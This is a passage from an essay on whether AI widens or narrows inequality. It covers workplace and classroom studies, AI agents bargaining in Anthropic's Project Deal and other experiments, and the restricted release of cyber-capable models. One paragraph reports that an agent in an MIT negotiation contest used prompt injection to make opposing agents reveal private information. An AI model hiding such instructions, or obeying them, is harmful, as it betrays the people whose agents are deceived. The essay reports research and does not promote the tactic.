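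Other implants turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. Willett and colleagues (2023) reached 62 words a minute with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, and Metzger and colleagues (2023) reached 78 with another patient, though both systems got about one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy to about 97 per cent at roughly 32 words a minute. People normally talk at around 160 words a minute, so these implants greatly help someone who has lost the ability to speak but would slow down anyone who hasn't.

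No implant has been shown to make a healthy person think better. The nearest evidence comes from people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded each patient's patterns of brain activity during successful remembering, then played them back through the electrodes. Performance on memory tasks improved by about 35 per cent. But the study was small, and many of the patients already had poor memories, so the same treatment might do nothing for a healthy brain. Brain surgery can also cause bleeding and infection, which makes it hard to justify an experiment on someone who isn't ill.

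In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a computer outside the body, which is also much easier to upgrade. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits of information a second. The bottleneck is how quickly the brain can make sense of that information, which a faster connection would not change. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another is also difficult, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

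This argument has become stronger since 2014, because AI models now do much of the reasoning that people once hoped to get from implants. An AI extender needs no surgery, and millions of people can buy the same one. Implants could still become attractive if they let people instruct computers much faster than by speaking or typing, but today's devices are slower than speech.

Governments have been more concerned with what brain devices reveal about their users. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, through a headset he had bought. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a legally non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises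 against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity.

Some campaigners also want the law to address inequality. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues have proposed a set of "neurorights" that includes fair access to mental enhancement. Chile's amendment protects people's brains and brain data, but it does not give anyone a right to enhancement.

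## AI assistants at work and in school

Millions of people already use the same few AI assistants, often for free. Even a tool that everyone has could make people more unequal, because some may get much more out of it than others. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a crane and a hammer. A weak crane operator can lift about as much as a strong one, so differences in strength hardly matter. A hammer makes them matter more, because a strong person can swing it faster and for longer.

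Suppose one analyst can write two reports a day without help and another can write four. If AI can produce five a day with hardly any help, both analysts can deliver five and the difference disappears. If AI instead makes each of them 50 per cent faster, they write three and six. The difference grows from two reports to three, although the better analyst still writes twice as many. The gap widens both in number of reports and in ratio only if the better analyst gets a larger percentage boost.

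### What computers did to earlier generations

Economists have long known that computers helped graduates more than people without degrees. In *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage*, Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2026) asked whether computers also helped more able people more than others with the same education, which could not be tested with most earlier data. They used a British household survey that had tested its members' cognitive ability. Their sample was 17,890 white people born in the UK between 1940 and 1984 who all had the school qualifications to apply to university. The oldest group turned 20 between 1960 and 1974 and had little exposure to computers. The youngest turned 20 between 1990 and 2004.

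Ichino and colleagues estimated each person's lifetime earnings and used them to infer a productivity weight for each type of worker. Among graduates, the weight for the top third by ability was about 3.3 times that for the bottom third in the oldest group, and 2.5 times in the youngest. Among people without a degree, the ratio fell from about 1.4 to 1.0. Over the same period, graduates became more productive relative to non-graduates at every level of ability. So technology seems to have increased the advantage of education and reduced the advantage of cognitive ability.

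Lifetime earnings rose for the least able graduates and fell for the others. The average earnings advantage of a degree barely changed, partly because there were far more graduates by the end. Ichino and colleagues illustrate the effect with two architects who start using design software. The less able one may gain more, because the other was already good at what the software does.

But Ichino and colleagues did not measure anyone's use of computers. They inferred its effect from people's birth years, and a lot else changed between those generations, including who went to university. The pattern also appears in non-routine and cognitive jobs, where computers should have helped most. However, the survey recorded those jobs only in 2011–2013, and Ichino and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive". The study covers only Britain, and Bigoni and colleagues, three of whom also wrote it,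 see no reason to assume AI will have the same effect.

### Support agents and writers

The first large workplace study of a chatbot-style assistant found that it helped less experienced and less skilled workers most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who were still waiting. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled ones became both faster and better, while the best became slightly faster and slightly worse. A 2023 version of the paper put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 per cent.

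If a novice resolves two issues an hour and an expert three, a gain of 34 per cent for the novice and none for the expert reduces the expert's lead from 50 per cent to about 12. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant narrowed the gap by spreading the methods of the best agents, whose conversations it had learned from. This is good for novices and their customers, but it makes experts easier to replace. Their skills were scarce, and the company now owns a copy that it can give to every new employee. The gaps between workers can therefore shrink while employers gain power over them and income shifts from labour to capital.

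ChatGPT made writers' results more equal too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and paid them more for better work. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. This group took 40 per cent less time, and the quality of its writing rose by 18 per cent. The working paper reports that weaker writers gained the most, which reduced the inequality between participants, and that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort and did not complement skill. Two people who hand in lightly edited ChatGPT drafts will get similar marks even if one of them writes far better than the other.

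These experiments tested AI models that are now outdated. The support assistant used a version of GPT-3, and the writers used GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT boosts productivity and quality for educated professionals, MIT study finds*. Newer models can do much more of this work alone. That might bring the remaining differences close to zero, but it would also give employers less reason to pay a person to be involved.

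A later and larger experiment points in the same direction. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 new support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. Alibaba gave a random half of them an assistant, based on its own Qwen models, that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Ni and colleagues divided them into five equal groups by their customer ratings in the month before the experiment, and estimated the effect of having the assistant on each group:

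| Earlier customer ratings | Time to identify the problem | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

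The best agents' customers were also slightly more likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents handled two or three chats at once, and the best ones began to spend longer away from each chat and reply more slowly later in the conversation.

But the effects at the two extremes look too large. The best agents used the assistant in only about 18 per cent of their chats. For their average rating to fall by 0.28 points, ratings in those chats would have to fall by about 1.5 points, on a scale that spans only four. Their replies became about 9 per cent slower, which hardly seems enough to make customers that angry. Some of the effect may be regression to the mean. An agent with unusually good ratings one month has probably been lucky and will tend to do worse the next, with or without AI, and the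 reverse is true of an agent with unusually bad ratings. Comparing agents only with untreated agents from the same fifth should cancel this out. Ni and colleagues say that random assignment gives them this comparison, but the effects are so large that some regression to the mean may remain.

The narrowing is easier to believe, since the American study found it too. But across all agents, the average rating rose by only 0.04 points, and customers came back with the same problem as often as before. The assistant made conversations quicker and more pleasant, but it didn't lead to better solutions because it couldn't change what Alibaba allowed its agents to offer.

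### Entrepreneurs, chess players and students

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult on WhatsApp. The others got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well did better with it, and owners who had been struggling did worse. Both the stronger and the struggling owners asked for advice, but the struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, where bad advice can cost money.

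Learning from AI also widened the skill gap between chess players, according to a study by Riedl and Bogert (2024) that Bigoni and colleagues cite as evidence for the hammer. Online players can have a chess program analyse a game they have just finished. Analysing defeats improved their later play and analysing victories did not, but most players preferred to look at their victories. Stronger players asked for more analysis and were more willing to look at their defeats, so they gained more. Because players chose for themselves when to use the program, differences in motivation may explain part of the result. The study still suggests that equal access to AI may not stop skill gaps from widening, since every player could use the same program.

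The Alibaba and Kenyan studies sorted people by how well they did their jobs before they had AI. In a newer experiment, that kind of ability did not predict who gained. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except AI. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent and the other group 48.

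Students gained more from ChatGPT if they were skilled at working with AI, by which Anand and Idan mean writing clear requests, checking the answers and refining them. Students with higher grades or more prior knowledge of the subject did not gain significantly more than others. Beginners gained the most if they were skilled at working with AI and much less if they weren't. Anand and Idan conclude that AI weakens one kind of inequality and introduces another, in a skill that schools neither teach systematically nor measure.

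This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Anand and Idan first say that students rated their own skill with AI, but later write that they inferred it from students' behaviour and never asked for a rating. The exam was also about language models, so students who were good at using ChatGPT may have learned more in the three days simply because they were more interested in how it works. And 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, while 9 dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been alike by the time of the exam.

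If the new divide is real, a simple study plan may help narrow it. Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also got a plan that listed the important topics and the order in which to study them. They scored 45 per cent on average, compared with 38 for beginners without a plan, and their scores were less spread out. The plan seemed to help students with little AI skill the most. These differences could be due to chance, because each group of beginners was small.

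### Levelling through lost skill

If every student in a class hands in ChatGPT's answers, the students will look very similar in ability, whatever they have learned. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students who had only their notes and textbooks. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the students who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it.

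A third group practised with a version of the chatbot that gave hints but not the full solution. Their practice scores rose even more, and they did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. So the harm came mainly from letting the chatbot do the exercises. Bigoni and colleagues describe a similar result from a programming course, where ChatGPT helped weaker students catch up, but mostly by reducing the effort they made.

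Workers don't always lose skill in this way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that support agents learned from their AI assistant, and the agents kept some of their gains when the software was down. Dozens of times a day, an agent who reads a good reply before sending it sees how an expert would handle the problem, and then has to deal with the customer's response. A student who copies the answer to an equation sees only the answer and can move on to the next exercise.

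Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a mathematical model of how reliance on AI could erode ability. In normal times, a person's output is

$$y = k \times G(a)$$

where *k* is the person's ability without AI, *a* is the share of mental work they hand over to AI, and *G* is the boost they get from doing so. Ability then changes from one period to the next:

$$k_{t+1} = (1-\delta)k_t + \ell(1-a_t) + \nu x_t$$

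A fraction *δ* of the person's ability fades. The second term is what they learn from the work they still do themselves, so it is zero if they hand everything over to AI. The last term is what they gain from deliberate practice, *x*. Because AI multiplies ability in this model, able people benefit the most from it, hand over more of their work and learn less. They eventually have less unaided ability than people who started with less.

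Meng presents this as a preliminary theory, and the evidence from Alibaba does not fit its prediction about who relies on AI. The weakest agents used the assistant in 39 per cent of their chats, about twice as often as the best agents. If that is typical and using AI does erode skill, the people who start behind will lose the most practice. Their unaided ability would fall further behind even as AI brought their work closer to everyone else's. That growing gap in ability would stay hidden until the AI failed, an examiner banned it or the employer stopped paying for it.

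Schools will have to decide which of the two abilities to test. Bigoni and colleagues argue that schools should let students use AI in assessments, because employers care about what people can do with the tools they will have at work. That makes sense for a final qualification in accounting, but less so for a twelve-year-old, who needs to know some mathematics herself to notice when the AI has made a mistake.

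### What decides the direction

AI has mostly narrowed gaps where it could do the difficult part of the task itself. A support agent needs the right reply to a common problem, and the assistant can usually supply it. The Kenyan owners had to decide which advice suited their business, and the chatbot could not do that for them. The same tool can therefore narrow gaps in one job and widen them in another. A newer model can also do the difficult part of some tasks that older models could not, so results from 2023 are weak evidence of which gaps AI narrows now.

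How much an AI assistant helps depends largely on whether the user can tell good output from bad. The economist Loury (2026) gives the example of a junior analyst whose AI system produces a polished financial report in seconds. The analyst may accept it as it is, while a more experienced colleague would question the assumptions and might discard it. Loury expects AI to increase inequality for some years because this kind of judgement is scarce and well-off families are better placed to teach it. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), management consultants with AI did better than those without it on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task beyond its abilities.

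People also gain more from AI when they know their own limits. Bigoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Caplin and colleagues (2024) in which the people who gained the most had low ability and knew it. They had good reason to follow the AI's advice, while people of equally low ability who overrate themselves will overrule the AI when it is right.

Time pressure might also favour able users, because asking good questions and checking the answers take time. Bigoni and colleagues propose an experiment with three groups: one without AI, one with AI and a strict time limit, and one with AI and no time limit. They predict that AI will help able people more than others under the time limit, and that the others will catch up when the limit is removed.

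The existing evidence only partly supports this. Support agents work under constant time pressure, yet the weaker ones gained the most, probably because they could check a suggested reply quickly. And when Anand and Idan made some beginners study with ChatGPT for four hours a day instead of three, their scores did not improve, which suggests that extra time helps only people who know how to use it.

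### From doing the work to managing agents

In nearly all of these experiments, people did a task themselves while a chatbot helped. With AI agents, the person decides what needs doing, divides it up and judges the results. An agent can take over more of the work than a chatbot, so it should be more helpful to people who could not do the work at all. For example, a shopkeeper who can't program could have an agent build her a website.

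But people may gain much more from good judgement when they manage agents than when they do the work themselves. Suppose each report contains one serious mistake, and one manager catches nine mistakes in ten while another catches six. If each checks one report a day, the second manager misses three more mistakes every ten days. If each has agents that write a hundred reports a day, the better manager misses 10 mistakes a day and the other misses 40. An employer would want the better manager to check as many of the reports as possible, and might not need the other one. In Sweden, able people had limited power partly because each could do only one day's work in a day. Agents let a person get more done in that time, although the manager's attention still limits how much one person can check. Handling even two or three chats at once may have slowed Alibaba's best human agents.

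In a theory by Agrawal and colleagues (2025), which Bigoni and colleagues discuss, AI does the routine knowledge work and highly creative people concentrate on questions that it cannot yet answer. Ordinary differences in ability would then matter less, while a small minority of people would matter more. The theory assumes that enough such questions remain and that people are better than AI at choosing them. If AI agents also become better at planning and checking, the best managers will lose their advantage, just as the best support agents did.

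## AI agents of unequal ability bargaining for people

When AI agents bargain with each other, one owner's gain can be the other's loss. This is different from writing reports, where a manager whose agents write better ones doesn't make anyone else's worse.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office messaging app. Nobody could step in, even to approve a deal, and one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

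Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged only the goods traded in one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

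In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku and got better prices. Anthropic compared prices across markets for the 161 items that sold at least twice. On average, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

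The average employee made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases in the real market. At these rates, the weaker model would have cost that person about $14 in worse prices, on top of the missed deals.

The choice of model mattered more than telling an agent to bargain aggressively. In the table below, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

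| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | about +$1 (p = 0.275) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Anthropic adjusted for that, which reduced the difference to $1. This comparison is weaker than the one between models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. Naming a high price may also be part of bargaining hard, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect.

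The experiment was a small pilot in which volunteers from a single company, Anthropic, traded cheap goods with colleagues. Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits if customers believe a better one is worth paying for. It also acknowledges that the price figures cover only completed deals, so Opus agents may have been better at finding keen buyers, and not only at haggling with them.

### Does it matter what people tell their agents?

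Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested instructions more carefully. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 employees in six offices swapped books through Claude agents. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book, then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. Being ruthless improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using Opus instead of Haiku improved it by 0.12.

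But the score measures how well each agent did against a ranking of books that Claude inferred from a five-minute chat. That ranking agreed with the person's own on only 61 per cent of pairs of books, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A better model may therefore score higher on the inferred ranking without getting the person much more of what they actually want. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about the people they represented.

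Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that then negotiated for them, and found that the instructions mattered. According to the summary in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the results varied more than when people bargained with each other directly. This suggests that agents don't remove the differences between good and bad negotiators.

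The two findings are compatible. Imas and colleagues gave everyone the same model, so the instructions accounted for more of the variation. Anthropic's employees also know a lot about AI and probably write more uniform instructions than the general public would. "Be ruthless" is also a crude instruction. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones.

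One of the most effective agents in that competition cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the AI reading it follows them. Clubic reports that this made opposing agents reveal private information. Someone who knows such tricks could beat an ordinary user even if both had the same model, much as students who were skilled at working with ChatGPT seemed to learn more from it.

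### Sellers have more to lose than buyers

Before Project Deal, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in a simulation. The researchers collected real retail prices for 100 electronic devices, vehicles and houses, and had agents bargain over 50 of them. They gave both agents the retail price, the buyer's agent its budget, and the seller's agent an estimate of the wholesale cost. Every model played both roles against every other model.

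The seller's model had much more influence on the price than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when the weakest model was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when the weakest model was selling.

Zhu and colleagues then calculated that buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 per cent less, than when both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers' profits would fall by a larger percentage than their prices. If a dealer pays $16,000 for a car and normally sells it for $20,000, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200. But the average price in these negotiations was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the figures, and the percentages may be different for phones.

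In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally. This may be because the employees were selling used belongings to one another, with no retail price to bargain from. A retail price gives even a weak buyer a rough upper limit.

Weaker models also made more mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted a price above its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for the best bargainers. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that bought a $1,000 iPhone for $900 on behalf of someone who wanted to spend $500. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, said he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

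Agents with larger budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and their average discount was almost 9 points smaller than that of agents with the smallest budgets. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A wealthy person could therefore get a worse deal than a poorer person using the same careless agent.

The evidence on whether larger models bargain better is less clear. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen model and found that the larger ones got better deals in both roles. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a similar trend among Google's Gemini models, but no consistent link across all the models tested. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because size is only a rough guide to capability. But it means paying for the biggest model won't always buy a better bargainer.

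Current agents also make poor use of what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood this early but often conceded without asking for anything valuable in return. Opening offers largely determined the final deal. This fits an example from Project Deal, where Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 because several agents wanted it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and got $35.

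### What an upgrade is worth

The buyer's saving of $2.45 in Project Deal is about 12 per cent of the mean price. Suppose a household spends $10,000 a year on things with negotiable prices, such as a used car, furniture and home repairs. A weaker agent would cost the household about $1,200 a year at 12 per cent, or about $200 at the 2 per cent that Zhu and colleagues found. This is only an illustration, because a percentage from $20 second-hand goods may not apply to cars, and nobody knows how much household spending agents will negotiate.

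A better agent is also worth more to people who spend more. If an upgrade costs $240 a year and saves 2 per cent, it pays for itself only for households with more than $12,000 a year of negotiable spending. A company that buys $100 million of supplies would save $2 million. A modest difference in quality could therefore add to existing inequality, because the people and companies with the most money have the best reason to buy the better agent.

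Most of this benefit comes from having a better agent than the other side, so it would disappear if everybody upgraded. In Anthropic's estimates, switching the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and switching the buyer's lowers it by $2.45. If both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents. Both people have then paid for a better model and gained little except protection against the other's.

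A trade that both sides want leaves both better off, but Opus agents seem to have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku agents. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 of them in the real market. If the other all-Opus market had a similar number, the mixed markets averaged about 205, so replacing half the agents with weaker ones didn't reduce trade.

Better agents can still create some value for both sides. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply contracts, a model's tier affected how often agents reached a deal and how much of the possible joint gain they achieved. When the seller made the first offer, the agents took about three rounds to agree, twice as many as theoretically ideal bargainers. They achieved 96 per cent of the possible gain before losses from delay, but only 66 per cent after them, compared with 93 per cent for the ideal bargainers. Faster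 agreement would benefit both sides, even if neither got a better price relative to the other.

### Losses that nobody notices

People with the weaker model in Project Deal didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one.

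These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. An average near 4 can hide unfair deals, because deals that favour opposite sides cancel out. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for the preference to be statistically significant. Preferring the Haiku result isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may care more about getting the right book than about saving $3. But Anthropic showed the employees what their agents had done in all four markets before they ranked the results, so they could make comparisons that a customer with one agent normally can't.

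Bad products usually lose customers, who notice the problem and switch. A person whose agent sells their bike for $38 doesn't know that another agent would have got $65, so they have no reason to complain, leave a bad review or pay for a better agent. The worse agent can therefore keep its customers indefinitely.

Keeping records wouldn't help most households much. Suppose luck and differences between products typically move a price up or down by 30 per cent. A person would then need about 100 deals with each of two agents to have a good chance of detecting a 12 per cent difference between them, and about 3,500 with each to detect a 2 per cent difference. A family might take several lifetimes to negotiate that many purchases, while a large retailer could do so in a morning and switch to the better model the same day.

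Agents may also differ in what they buy, which is even harder to notice. Since October 2026, AI agents have been able to search and buy from the catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops. For Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, a writer gave each of three Claude models the same list of 20 coffee products 50 times. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the most-reviewed product, a dark roast, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times. Neither choice is obviously worse, so the customer would probably never find out that the model had affected it.

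In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects people to see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. He asks whether someone harmed by an outcome could reach anybody with the authority to correct it. The law partly solves this problem for human agents. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, who usually can't check for themselves. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client.

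For now, AI companies are working out the rules for how their agents bargain themselves. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while reaching a fair result. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. But an agent can follow such rules perfectly and still bargain poorly, so they would not close the gap in ability. Closing it would take something like guaranteeing everyone an agent of some baseline ability.

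### What running many agents adds

A person with many agents can get quotes from many sellers and take the best one. Suppose dealers' final prices for the same car have a standard deviation of $500. The best of five quotes will be about $580 below the average, the best of ten about $770, and the best of a hundred about $1,250. Each extra quote adds less to the savings, just as each extra embryo adds less for parents choosing among them. A better model could also lower each quote, so someone with many good agents would get both savings.

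This kind of search doesn't necessarily favour the rich, because ten cheap agents capture most of the benefit of a hundred. Those ten could do in minutes what now takes a buyer several weekends. If most buyers used agents this way, dealers would have to compete harder. But if every buyer sent a hundred agents, dealers might stop answering even serious enquiries, because most of the buyers would go elsewhere.

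A small bargaining advantage is worth more to a large company because it applies to more deals. A seller whose agents get $2.68 more per item earns an extra $2.68 million on a million sales. The seller can also test different instructions for its agents on thousands of customers and keep the instructions that work, which a customer who makes a few purchases a year can't do.

Companies have begun to use agents in real negotiations. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports that agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY agreed on the price of a US government bond trade, which people then approved. BNY's head of global markets said the technology could open parts of the market to participants for whom hiring people didn't make sense. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, however, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect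 a huge economy of agents to emerge without anyone designing it, and they list worse inequality among its risks.

### Why consumers might gain anyway

Many consumers now face professional sellers alone or don't negotiate at all, so for them the right comparison is often between a weak agent and none. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, even GPT-3.5, the weakest bargainer, got about 3 per cent off the retail price when buying from DeepSeek-R1. A person who would have paid full price is better off with that discount, even though a stronger agent would have got 6 per cent. But sellers might respond by raising their retail prices, and people without an agent would then pay more than they do now.

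Cheap agents could also do some of the work of a lawyer or broker. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent could challenge an unfair charge, compare the small print of several contracts, or find other customers with the same complaint. A company that can ignore one angry customer would have more trouble ignoring 50,000 who coordinate their complaints.

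Online platforms can stop much of this by refusing to deal with agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service. Amazon has also sued the AI company Perplexity, and Pattison and colleagues think the case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. Even a very capable agent is of little use to a customer if the shop can lawfully block it. A better agent also doesn't remove a seller's market power. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, buyers did worse against a monopoly whichever model they used.

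The gap between agents may also shrink as all of them improve, because there is a limit to how much either side can gain from a bargain. If a seller will accept $50 for a chair and a buyer will pay up to $70, even a perfect negotiator can gain at most $20. Once cheap agents are good enough to get a reasonable share of that, a better one can gain little more. There isn't much evidence of this yet. Qwen models were still improving with size at the top of the range that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had obvious room for improvement. If the most capable models learn to use what they know about the other side before cheap ones do, the gap will grow before it shrinks. It will also last longer if sellers can use models that their customers aren't allowed to buy.

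## Restricted release of the strongest AI models

In 2026, AI companies began openly restricting access to their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a model so good at breaking into computer systems that they let only approved organisations use its full abilities. Everyone else had to wait or got a version that refused certain requests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the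 problem.

A criminal can use such a flaw to break in, but the software's maker can also repair it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. After that, the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way.

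By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

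*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic released a new model of about the same strength under two names on 9 June. The public got Claude Fable 5, with separate AI systems called classifiers screening each request. If a request concerned hacking, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and only the existing partners could use it. Anthropic says that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions never switched to the older model. The public had therefore waited nine weeks for comparable help with most kinds of work, and still couldn't get it for hacking.

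Three days later, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic wanted to make sure it complied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific reason, but that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this method uncover only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which rival models could also find. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government later lifted the order, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and Fable 5 to the public.

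### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of its own strongest model, Astra, for similar reasons. On 7 August 2026 it said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

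On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met this standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model took control of a computer through a web page opened in a well-protected browser, and that it gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

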